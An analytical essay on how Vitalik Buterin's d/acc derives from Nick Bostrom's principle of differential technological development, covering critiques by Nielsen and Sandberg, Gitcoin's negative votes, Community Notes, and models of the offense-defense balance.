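# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development

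## Bostrom's principle of differential technological development

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, published a principle in 2002 that he named differential technological development (DTD). Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed d/acc in November 2023 as a way to speed up technology selectively. His proposal derives from Bostrom's principle.

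Bostrom's principle is that societies should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, by speeding up the former and slowing the latter. He proposed it in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper about risks that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 percent, and he expected many of the gravest risks to come from technologies that nobody had yet built. People usually make technology safe by trial and error, but an existential disaster allows no second trial, so any protection has to be ready beforehand.

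### The argument of 2002

Bostrom argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. He ties this claim to the world at the time he was writing, with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Under those conditions, no ban will be watertight. Imperfect enforcement may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a little smuggled refrigerant does little damage. But a single breach could end humanity if the technology is a destructive robot that copies itself in the wild, so a ban on it would require perfect enforcement, which is unavailable.

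People can still affect how fast various technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive, although Bostrom notes that how much they can do so depends on who "we" are. He therefore recommends "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", giving priority to beneficial technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

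The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal even if humanity eventually invents them all. Bostrom later strengthened his claim about commerce into a "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In the 2024 book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg accepts the conjecture for the sake of argument and asks what a different order would have changed. He points out that there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, the Americas could have escaped the massive pandemics that followed European contact.

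Bostrom's main example is molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical building of machines to atomic precision. Mature nanotechnology would let someone make bacteria-sized robots that replicate and feed on organic matter, and a malicious person could destroy the biosphere by releasing them. Bostrom judged such robots considerably easier to develop than a defense against them, which would have to resemble a global immune system. Without intervention, the robots would probably come first, leaving a period of vulnerability before the defense was ready. Under DTD, societies would deploy the defenses before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities, because a technology that many already share is extremely hard to contain. Bostrom conceded that even then, states with nanotechnology might enter an arms race, and that in a crisis each might see an advantage in striking first.

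In biotechnology, he wanted research to advance on vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while governments delayed biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible. He used a then-recent case to show that protection does not keep up by itself. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for pest control had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they then published the work in the open literature.

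The paper drew on an older debate. The engineer Eric Drexler had discussed both self-replicating machines and an "active shield" against them in his mid-1980s book *Engines of Creation*. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, responded to such prospects in *Wired* by calling on scientists to relinquish the most dangerous lines of research. Bostrom cites both men and thanks Joy for discussions, but his doubts about bans apply equally to relinquishment, which works only if nearly everyone takes part.

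Bostrom had a further reason to reject a halt to technology in general. A civilization that never developed its technology would lose most of its potential, which on his definition is an existential disaster. A general slowdown would also delay protective technologies such as vaccines, not only weapons. *Differential progress*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, describes DTD as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

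### Advances that help both sides

Many advances help attackers and defenders alike. Bostrom treats an advance that helps both equally as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes it. Such an advance may still bring other benefits, such as protection against natural hazards.

A simple model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a different answer. In it, safety draws on everything that large organizations can do, while the threat comes from small organizations that lag some years behind. Call the full stock of capabilities A, its yearly growth rate g and the lag T years. The small organizations then hold A/(1+g)^T. If safe uses arise in proportion s and offensive uses in proportion o, the ratio of safe to offensive capabilities is

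sA / (oA/(1+g)^T) = (s/o) × (1+g)^T

and this rises with g. With a lag of ten years, growth of 2 percent a year makes the ratio 1.22 times s/o, and growth of 4 percent makes it 1.48 times. Faster science helps the defender, who gets everything first, even if science yields far more offensive technology than defensive.

This result depends entirely on the lag. If AI gives small organizations immediate access to a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for, the ratio becomes (s/o) / ((1−x)/(1+g)^T + x), and the speed of science ceases to affect it as x approaches 1. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker that is itself a state at the frontier. Even where the ratio improves, faster science also increases the stock of offensive capabilities, and a better ratio may not help much against a weapon that needs to be used only once. The model therefore doesn't support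 faster science in general, and Bostrom's rule needs a qualification about who is ahead, which his exception for responsible countries roughly supplies.

### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

The argument moves quickly from the claim that bans don't fully work to the conclusion that people should work on timing instead. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technological risk, thinks this is too dismissive of bans. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

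Nielsen's historical example is nuclear technology. Public opposition did not end nuclear power, but he finds it plausible that it stopped or considerably delayed certain types of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential. Opponents did this without a direct legislative ban, by raising the cost of development until much of the field went unexplored. One could reply that a technology too costly to develop has no large commercial potential, which would leave Bostrom's claim intact. Nielsen anticipates this reply and answers that if public sentiment can take commercial potential away, that potential is far from intrinsic to the technology. The claim that commercial potential makes a technology unstoppable then becomes much less informative, since opponents can reduce that potential.

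Nielsen also doubts that capabilities always spread quickly once somebody has them. The Dutch company ASML has a de facto monopoly on advanced machines for printing computer chips, and in 2018 the United States began pressing it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen expects others could eventually replicate the machines, but perhaps only after well over a decade.

In his chapter, Sandberg reviews a broader range of bans, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds none that was fully effective. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code crosses borders easily. A 1995 United Nations protocol against blinding laser weapons did better. It was adopted before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them appears to have stayed low, though some militaries have built dazzling weapons that may partly get around the ban. Sandberg concludes that bans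 can work where the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives are strong and where many parties are involved.

This supports the qualification about rare materials and large factories that Bostrom attached to his premise. The premise remains plausible for something like a self-replicating robot, but it is weaker as a statement about technology in general.

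DTD requires only a delay, so a ban can be useful even if it eventually fails. A ban that holds for fifteen years gives people fifteen years to build defenses, though it can't keep a replicator out of the world forever. In the section before he introduces DTD, Bostrom himself relies on delay, proposing temporary limits on advanced nanotechnology, backed by force as a last resort, until countermeasures are in place. Nielsen's objection therefore damages the premise more than the principle, since nobody can "retard" a dangerous technology without some means of slowing it, and an imperfect ban is one.

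There is also evidence that people can deliberately speed up a technology, as the principle recommends. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, but he thinks they are bad models because both consumed a noticeable part of a superpower's budget under the pressure of an arms race. Solar power is a better model. Its supporters wanted a substitute for fossil fuels and kept investing while it was uncompetitive, and the price of a solar module fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total volume shipped.

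Acceleration also has a structural advantage, because it may need only one actor, while restraint needs almost everyone. If twenty well-meaning laboratories could each release a harmful technology, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking it for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one would release it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this problem the unilateralist's curse. For a protective technology, the same arithmetic helps, because one funder who sees its value can be enough.

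### From *Superintelligence* to the Oxford paper

Bostrom's later work extended his concern with the order of development beyond technology. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) wrote that a civilization also needs insight and global coordination, and warned that some technological capabilities could mean doom if they came before enough of both. He pictured discovery as drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is an easily made technology that causes extremely widespread harm and against which effective defense is infeasible. Accelerating defense cannot help against such a technology, so only the slowing half of DTD or better coordination could.

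In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, Bostrom used the principle to examine how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies affects the risks. In 2002, he had already listed superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early. The book became the usual reference for the idea, and Sandberg's chapter traces the concept to it, although the term first appeared twelve years earlier.

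Bostrom reworded his definition in a 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology would very probably devastate civilization unless civilization greatly strengthened policing and global governance. Nielsen quotes the new wording beside the original. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to slow the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, but in 2019 he wanted to slow their "development", which includes laboratory research. He also singled out technologies that "raise the level of existential risk", whereas he had earlier referred only to dangerous ones. His beneficial technologies now included those that reduce existential risks "posed by nature", so a system for deflecting asteroids would plainly qualify.

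In later publications, according to the EA Forum, Bostrom also counted institutional designs, ideologies and concepts as technologies. Under this broader definition, DTD covers nearly any progress that lowers risk, including a better treaty or voting rule.

A group mostly at Oxford, including Sandberg, worked to turn the principle into something a research funder could use. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) takes as its precedent climate policy, in which governments both restricted coal and oil and advanced low-emission technologies. It proposes looking at a whole portfolio of technologies, finding the cases in which one reduces the risk of another, and changing their relative timing.

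Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that can lower a risk, based on what they do to its source. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Sandberg's chapter, which builds on the paper, gives two examples: carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant, and the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use. Adding the locks late caused problems, as the military resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been set to all zeros. A defensive technology leaves the risky technology unchanged but reduces the harm it does, as seat belts do for cars. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

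Bostrom's 2002 examples were nearly all defensive in this sense. Substitutes add a way to reduce the commercial pressure he thought unstoppable, which his argument lacked. Buyers who can get the same benefit from a safer product have less reason to want the dangerous one, and no one has to enforce a ban.

The approach requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to be able to alter the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable". They also argue that intervention can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which fits the climate case, where fossil fuels had a head start of more than a century.

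The paper's claims became more modest with revision. In October 2022, *Differential technology development* proposed a "responsible innovation principle". By December 2023, its abstract described the principle as one lens for generating options, and no substitute for wider governance of innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the same kinds of protective technology and the same two demands but drops Bostrom's term from the title.

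## What Buterin took from the principle and what he added

Sandbrink and colleagues wrote for research funders. A year later, Buterin presented the same idea to programmers and investors, who were then arguing about whether technology in general should advance faster.

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for more enthusiasm about technology and for building it through markets. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technological progress in general to go faster, was gaining followers at the same time. In *My techno-optimism*, dated 27 November, Buterin (2023) agreed with much of this. His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows both world wars as dips, but they are much smaller than the long rise. He also thought American drug regulators were far too willing to delay new treatments.

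Buterin disagreed with the accelerationists that speed is enough. He thought that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", and that the pursuit of profit won't by itself lead in the right direction. For instance, the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels, which Sandberg also uses as an example, improved so much because people worried about climate change kept working on them. Buterin was also uneasy about the e/acc enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to him to require faith that the dominant power would reliably be on the right side.

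Buterin also criticized attempts to make AI safe by putting a small group in charge. Ten days before the essay appeared, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board existed partly to stop the company from doing something dangerous to benefit its investors. Employees threatened to resign together, and Altman was back within days. Buterin called the structure "an abject failure" because five unaccountable people had made key decisions based on secret information and refused to explain them. He saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world, which give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope the group uses it well. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast, he named the OpenAI affair as one of the triggers for the essay.

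The affair is ambiguous evidence for his reading. The board lost to a spontaneous revolt by the staff, who sided with a billionaire, so one could equally conclude that the board had too little power to do its job. Buterin's complaint about secrecy holds either way, since a board that explains nothing is unlikely to keep anyone's support.

### The acknowledged debt

Buterin's core idea is that some technologies favor defense and are worth promoting, while others favor offense and people should discourage them. He writes that this idea "has roots in effective altruist literature", where it is called differential technology development. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) He recommends the 2022 Oxford paper by Sandbrink and colleagues as a good exposition and reproduces a diagram from it. Near the end of the essay, he calls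 d/acc "a re-branding of the effective-altruist idea of differential technology development", with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He never mentions Bostrom, so his documented debt to Bostrom is indirect, through the Oxford paper.

The "re-branding" phrase deserves less weight than it usually gets. It comes from a list in which Buterin tells eight kinds of reader how d/acc fits what they already believe. In the same list, he tells accelerationists that d/acc is a subspecies of e/acc, and libertarians that it is a subspecies of techno-libertarianism. The earlier passage is better evidence that d/acc descends from Bostrom's principle, because there Buterin is explaining the idea rather than recruiting for it.

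Two days after Buterin's essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) described it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* as a thoughtful account of what taking differential technology development seriously would mean. Nielsen did name Bostrom, and used Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis to question whether d/acc goes far enough.

Buterin gives four words for the "d" in d/acc. He took *differential*, the idea of speeding up some technologies and not others, from Bostrom's principle and added the other three. *Defense* is his criterion for choosing which technologies to speed up. He counts as an attack anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, so defense includes protection against scams as well as invasions. *Decentralization* means that the protection should not depend on a large central authority. *Democracy* refers to open self-government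 and to the tools that help a community decide things together.

Buterin's definition of the core idea mentions only offense and defense. In the Oxford paper, Sandbrink and colleagues also wanted safer versions of risky technologies and substitutes for them. Buterin does praise one substitute, solar power, at length.

### From defense to free government

Bostrom wanted protective technology because it lowers the risk of catastrophe. Buterin similarly argues that where defense is easy, fewer people die, less wealth is destroyed, and people waste less time on conflict. He adds the political claim that these conditions also help free and open government survive.

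Switzerland is his main example. Its provinces hold a great deal of power, its citizens settle major questions by referendum, and many of them don't know who the president is. He credits part of its survival to good political strategy and another large part to the Alps. He makes the same point about Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia, where the political scientist James C. Scott described peoples who lived outside any state. His contrasting example is the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to cavalry. He also borrows from the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones. He told 80,000 Hours that people on the Mongolian steppe must conquer or be conquered, while people on an island are safe enough to care about trade and freedom.

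The essay leaves the mechanism mostly implicit, but Buterin (2025) explains it in *d/acc*, a follow-up written a year later. Where defense is hard, a period of war of everyone against everyone is likely, followed by rule of the strongest. People accept a strong protector because they can't protect themselves, and the protector then stays in power.

This mechanism is reasonable, but Buterin's geographic examples illustrate it more than they support it. He picked a few places that fit and did not compare them with places that don't, which are easy to find. North Korea is mountainous and a dictatorship. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was an island country, yet it spent more than two centuries under a military government that severely restricted foreign trade. Mongolia itself, on the steppe between Russia and China, has held competitive elections since 1990. A country that is hard to invade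 can also spend its strength on invading others. The British Empire, which Buterin offered in the interview as an example of a maritime power, was comparatively free at home but ruled hundreds of millions of people abroad who had no say in it.

Buterin gives two counterexamples himself. In the follow-up he says he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle is an effective defensive technology, but its lord could use it against his own peasants as well as against a rival. In the original essay he quotes a Chinese proverb, that the sky is high and the emperor far away, to argue that distance limits a tyrant. He adds that distance can also let local strongmen steal and oppress.

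A weaker claim still holds. Easy defense protects whoever controls the defenses, so it helps an existing free community last if its members control them, but it doesn't create such a community. Scott's highlanders fit this version well, since by his account many had gone to the hills to escape lowland states.

Most of the technologies Buterin wants also differ from mountains like the Alps in that they don't keep out armies. An air filter, for example, keeps out viruses, and no government has survived or fallen because of one. To connect air filters with freedom, Buterin needs a further argument about how communities deal with harm.

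### Why not punish the attackers?

That argument comes from Gitcoin Grants, an experimental program that funds projects around Ethereum through quadratic funding, a method that favors projects with many donors. In the method's basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if a hundred people give $1 each, it gets (100 × 1)², or $10,000. A central pool pays the difference between that amount and the donations, scaled down to the money available.

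In round 4, some of the highest earners were Twitter personalities whose influence people disagreed about. One account, Antiprosynthesis, received $13,813. Buterin concluded that the method was flawed because donors could signal that a project did good but not that it did harm. Taken to the extreme, a neutral version "would fund both sides of a war". He proposed allowing negative contributions. *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, which he posted the day after his review of the round, gives the rule that each donor chooses whether the square root of their contribution is added or subtracted. If two people give $9 each in favor of a project and a third spends $4 against it, the project gets (3 + 3 − 2)², or $16, instead of (3 + 3)², or $36, and other projects share the difference.

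Gitcoin tried negative contributions in round 5, in the spring of 2020. According to Gitcoin's announcement, they applied only to the media projects. Buterin wrote in the 2023 essay, "Lots of people hated it." In his retrospective from the time, which HackerNoon republished as *reviewing the gitcoin grants round 5* (2020), he reported that very few people made negative contributions and that the effect on the results was negligible. Even so, some opponents made a point of giving money to every project that somebody had penalized.

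He concludes from this that decentralized communities in general find it very hard to respond to harm, and that their attempts easily turn into mob justice. He thinks this is also why even democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. Nielsen found the lesson plausible and offered short sellers as a parallel, since people tend to dislike investors who profit when a company fails.

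One grant round in one online community is weak evidence for a claim about human psychology. Many of the opponents also said they would mind less if the penalties were invisible, which suggests that they objected to public shaming more than to collective judgment. Buterin concluded in 2020 that some filter against bad projects would have to exist in the long run. The ozone treaty he praises elsewhere in the essay shows that many parties can successfully agree to restrict something harmful, but those parties were governments with the power to enforce the terms at home, so the case doesn't refute a claim about decentralized mechanisms.

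If punishing is hard, there are two alternatives. One is to put up with the harm, which Buterin recommends for offensive speech and for lifestyles that other people find disgusting. He thinks this tolerance is much of the value of the idea of freedom. The other is to use protective technology to make the harm harder to inflict, which reduces the need for coercion. If software is secure, governments have less need to invade people's privacy to catch each hacker. Good tools for blocking people and spotting scams reduce conflict over censorship, and fast vaccines leave less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

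This is his most original step, and it doesn't depend on the geography. It does have limits, and Buterin himself acknowledges that nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor. It also works only where potential victims can shield themselves, so it would have done little for the ozone layer. And it may still involve coercion. To get clean air in every school and restaurant, a city would probably have to require the owners to install the equipment, though most people would find that mandate much easier to live with than a lockdown.

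### The map of defensive technologies

Buterin divides defense between the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides the first by size, into large-scale physical defense and defense against microbes. He divides the second by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defense when they can, as when someone empties a stranger's account, and information defense when they can't, as with a disputed news story.

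For large-scale physical defense, Buterin cares more about infrastructure that keeps working than about missile shields. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation. His example of resilient infrastructure is Starlink, which connects a small dish on the ground to satellites in low orbit, so a town can stay online after an attacker cuts its cables and destroys its phone masts. Ukraine has relied on it heavily. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he asked for a "Starlink of electricity", meaning independent solar power for every home and village. He was warier of weapons, even defensive ones, because an engineer who enters the field to help in one war can't control which war comes next.

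Buterin wants buildings that make infection less likely without anyone having to do anything. One candidate is far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light that damages airborne viruses and bacteria but has a wavelength so short that the outermost layer of skin absorbs nearly all of it. Balvi, a fund that began with a windfall of a joke cryptocurrency, pays for research on the lamps and requires its projects to be open source. In the interview, Buterin imagined a plague in which each case infects 18 others. He thought that number might fall to nine or less if lamps or filters cleared a typical particle from a room in a minute instead of an hour. Nine would still be catastrophic, but the lamps are worth having because they leave a smaller reduction for early detection, masks and vaccines, which have to bring the number below one.

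His favorite tool for cyber defense is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A website could use these proofs to keep out large numbers of fake accounts. A modern passport contains a digital signature from the government that issued it. A program on the owner's phone can check the signature and prove that the owner holds a valid passport, without revealing the owner's name or passport number. It can also produce a code that is the same every time the same person runs it, which lets the website check that a real person is registering for the first time. Websites now often guard against fake accounts by blocking people who use privacy software, or by putting extra hurdles in front of visitors from poorer countries.

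Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is his example of information defense. Users write short corrections to other people's posts and rate each other's notes. A simple majority would let the larger political camp win, so the algorithm tries to explain every rating with a few numbers, roughly like this:

rating ≈ friendliness of the rater + helpfulness of the note + (rater's polarity × note's polarity)

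Polarity is a position on a political spectrum that the algorithm infers from the ratings alone. If only one side praises a note, the last term accounts for that praise and the note's helpfulness stays low. Polarity can't explain the ratings of a note that both sides like, so its helpfulness rises and X displays it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin cited a note correcting the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for Covid deaths as a daily one. He conceded that the system had struggled during the war in Gaza, when notes sometimes arrived a day after everybody had made up their minds.

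Next to Community Notes, Buterin puts pol.is, a discussion tool with a similar algorithm that finds points on which opposed groups agree. He admits that critics could justly accuse him of "shoehorning", because defense means protecting well-meaning people from ill-meaning ones (or from nature), and pol.is helps well-meaning people reach a consensus. He writes that it is "not defense acceleration per se" and calls it democracy acceleration instead. In the 2025 follow-up, he tried to fix this mismatch by adding a third dimension to the chart, running from "survive" to "thrive". This means that d/acc favors some technologies for reasons that have nothing to do with protection.

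Other technologies are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Buterin answers that unclear boundaries don't discredit a principle, just as they don't discredit the idea of freedom.

### Decentralization as a separate test

Email is the clearest example of what the political "d"s add. Buterin points out that the need to keep out spam has left a few large companies in control of email. It is now very hard to run one's own mail server or start a new provider. A good spam filter is a modest success by Bostrom's principle, since it protects people, but Buterin lists this concentration of control among the setbacks.

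In the 2025 follow-up, Buterin explicitly asks for technologies that shift the balance toward defense without "handing over more power to centralized authorities". In his view, people who want decentralization without defense may avoid a dictatorship for a while, but they live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over for good. Those who want only defense end up trusting a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. His examples are government-funded virus research, which may have caused the Covid pandemic, and the World Health Organization, which was slow to accept that the disease spreads through the air. As an extreme case, he quotes a scenario of Bostrom's in which everyone wears a surveillance device called the "freedom tag", though he doesn't name Bostrom.

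Buterin says there is "an inherent tie" between defense and decentralization, because decentralized societies do best where defense is easy. That may be so, but defensive technology doesn't reliably spread power, which is why he needs a second test for decentralization. Castles and spam filters are both defensive, and both concentrated power. Starlink, which is on his list, keeps people connected when the infrastructure around them has failed, but a single company owns it and can decide where it works.

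The test is also hard to apply, because control can be concentrated even where the rules are open. Nielsen observes that he could in principle rewrite his open-source web browser, but in practice he uses it as it comes, as nearly everyone does. On this view, technology gives power to the people who make the tools, regardless of the license. Buterin has since put more weight on governance than on licenses. The news site ForkLog reports that in a later essay he asks every serious project to have a decentralization model as well as a business model. He cites Lido, a pool that holds 24 percent of the currency securing the Ethereum network, and considers it safe because many independent operators run it.

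Decentralization also makes defensive technology harder to fund. Nielsen's main economic objection to d/acc is that safety is a public good, which markets undersupply because the people who provide it capture little of its value. He notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines kept almost none of the benefit they created. Inventors usually keep more through patents, but Buterin wants vaccines that any modern medical facility can produce from open instructions. He accepts that avoiding central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary. He proposes better ways to fund public goods. In one, jurors compare small samples of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgments to the rest. He presents this as the latest of several attempts, after earlier versions turned into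 popularity contests or favored well-connected people.

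## Offense-defense balance and whether technologies can be sorted by it

Anyone who wants to fund defensive technology has to decide which technologies are defensive. Buterin decides using the offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war. Applying Bostrom's principle requires a similar way to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones.

### One name for several measures

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis introduced the theory in 1978 to explain how likely states are to fight. Neither side gains much by striking first when defense is easier, but when offense is easier, even a peaceful state may attack because it fears that its rival will. Jervis treated whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones as a separate question. Sorting technologies also requires being able to tell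 them apart, since defense can be easier overall even if most weapons serve both purposes.

An old rule of thumb for ground war is that the invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many people believe attackers have the advantage in computer networks, but scholars have debated this for decades. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side and considered how AI might change them. He found that the field has too many facets for a single answer.

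One difficulty is that "offense-defense balance" can mean the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage attacks do, or the power to coerce others. Lohn also includes inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

These measures can disagree about the same technology. A nuclear missile can destroy a city and costs far less than a reliable defense against it, so it favors offense by both cost and damage. But if two countries can each retaliate after an attack, neither has much incentive to start one, so the same missiles favor defense by Jervis's original measure. Lohn gives a similar example from computer security. Hacking increases a small country's influence by letting it threaten a more advanced country's many digital targets. Yet the attacks themselves may become rarer or milder, because hacking also relieves tension. Even a single measure can be hard to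 apply, since estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of about a million.

Lohn therefore doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. He finds it more useful to ask how a new technology shifts the balance, since a shift toward defense is worthwhile whichever side is ahead now. A funder then doesn't have to make the difficult judgment of which side is ahead, but still has to choose how to measure the shift. The choice matters because a technology can reduce the damage from attacks while increasing the incentive to launch them.

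### Nielsen's hard cases

A shield against nuclear missiles may be such a technology. President Ronald Reagan proposed one for the United States in the 1980s, and it looks purely defensive, since it only stops incoming weapons. Many analysts objected that a country behind a working shield has less to fear from retaliation, and so is more likely to strike first. A shield might also have provoked the Soviet Union into acting rashly.

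The shield is one of Nielsen's five examples of technologies that informed people could sort in opposite ways. Another is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines armed with nuclear missiles can devastate a country, but their purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the classification may depend on the owner's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily the owner could use the same missiles to strike first.

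Nielsen has heard people say that brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer, are obviously defensive, because they may strengthen human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future AI. He has also heard that they are obviously offensive, because a company or government might use them to influence or even dominate the people who wear them.

Nielsen thinks vaccines are defensive on balance, but a state can harm a group by denying it a vaccine. It could also immunize its own people and then release the disease, much as some invaders supposedly infected native populations with smallpox while relying on their own immunity. Nielsen's last example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Some people see it as protection against global warming, but Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms of it that would let individuals drastically change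 the climate on their own.

In most of these cases, whether a technology favors offense or defense depends on who has it and what else they have. A missile shield can't hurt anyone by itself, but it makes its owner's other weapons more usable. A vaccine helps an attacker mainly when one side can keep it from the other, so publishing instructions for making vaccines, as Buterin wants, would remove much of that danger. A brain-computer interface is safer if the wearer controls its software than if the manufacturer does. It therefore makes more sense to sort a technology together with a plan for who will get it than to sort it alone.

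### What Buterin's replies give a funder

Buterin expects some mistakes in classification. He counts nuclear weapons as offense-favoring and nuclear power as neutral, and he accepts that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He thinks "ambiguity at the edges" is no more a reason to give up the principle than it is to give up freedom.

This is a fair defense of having a principle. Nielsen himself accepts that flame-retardant building materials and improvements in aircraft safety clearly reduce risk. But missile shields and vaccines are among the first examples of defense that most people would give, not edge cases. The clear cases also tend to be technologies that already exist, whereas people need the principle mainly for new ones, whose long-run effects are much harder to foresee.

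Nielsen worries about this because funders increasingly choose projects because they count as DTD, and a poor definition could lead them to fund something harmful. He recommends that independent evaluators from diverse backgrounds judge, and regularly reassess, whether a line of work qualifies. Buterin's reply is compatible with this advice but doesn't replace it.

The cryptographer Wei Dai argued that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a single direction that favors offense could cause human extinction. In reply to this kind of worry, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that one offense-dominant domain isn't a failure by itself, because defense-dominant domains can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors offense more than it did a thousand years ago.

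A strong defense makes up for a weak one only if the attacker has to get past both. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a computer system and a 90 percent chance of making a dangerous pathogen. If the attack requires both, it succeeds 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of the time, so good computer security compensates for weak biological defense. If either is enough, the attack succeeds 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 91 percent of the time, and good computer security hardly helps. Wei Dai worries that one route may be enough, in which case Buterin's reply fails. Buterin concedes that the transition could be dangerous even if technology eventually settles in a state that favors defense.

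His replies justify having a principle, but they aren't enough to decide what to fund. A funder still has to work out which route of attack a project would block and whether attackers could use another.

### How more investment can change the winner

The balance can also shift when attackers and defenders both invest more, an effect Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined in 2019. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes their result for computer security. Increases in investment tend to help the attacker when total investment is low and the defender once it is high. This is because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who invests enough can plausibly find them all.

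A simple illustration, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model, shows the turn. Suppose a system has 10 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability p, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability q. The attacker can use a flaw only after finding it, and only if the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability p(1 − q). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

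1 − (1 − p(1 − q))^10

If the two sides are equally good, so that p = q, this chance rises and then falls:

| p = q | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 9.5% |

If the attacker and defender each have a 0.1 chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker finds few. At 0.5, the attacker finds about half of the flaws, and the defender has missed about half of those. At 0.99, the attacker finds nearly all the flaws, but the defender has already fixed almost all of them.

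In this illustration, giving everyone a better tool for finding flaws helps attackers until p and q reach 0.5 and defenders after that, whereas Bostrom treated an advance that helps both sides equally as neutral for security. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin imagined the extreme case, in which everyone has a perfect bug finder. Developers would run it automatically before releasing their code, and attackers would find no bugs left to exploit.

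Getting there requires the defender to keep up. If the attacker reaches 0.99 while the defender stays at 0.5, the chance of a usable flaw is 99.9 percent. Murphy and Stone think many organizations are likely to fall behind. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Such firms could often manage with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheap enough that these firms will be targeted too.

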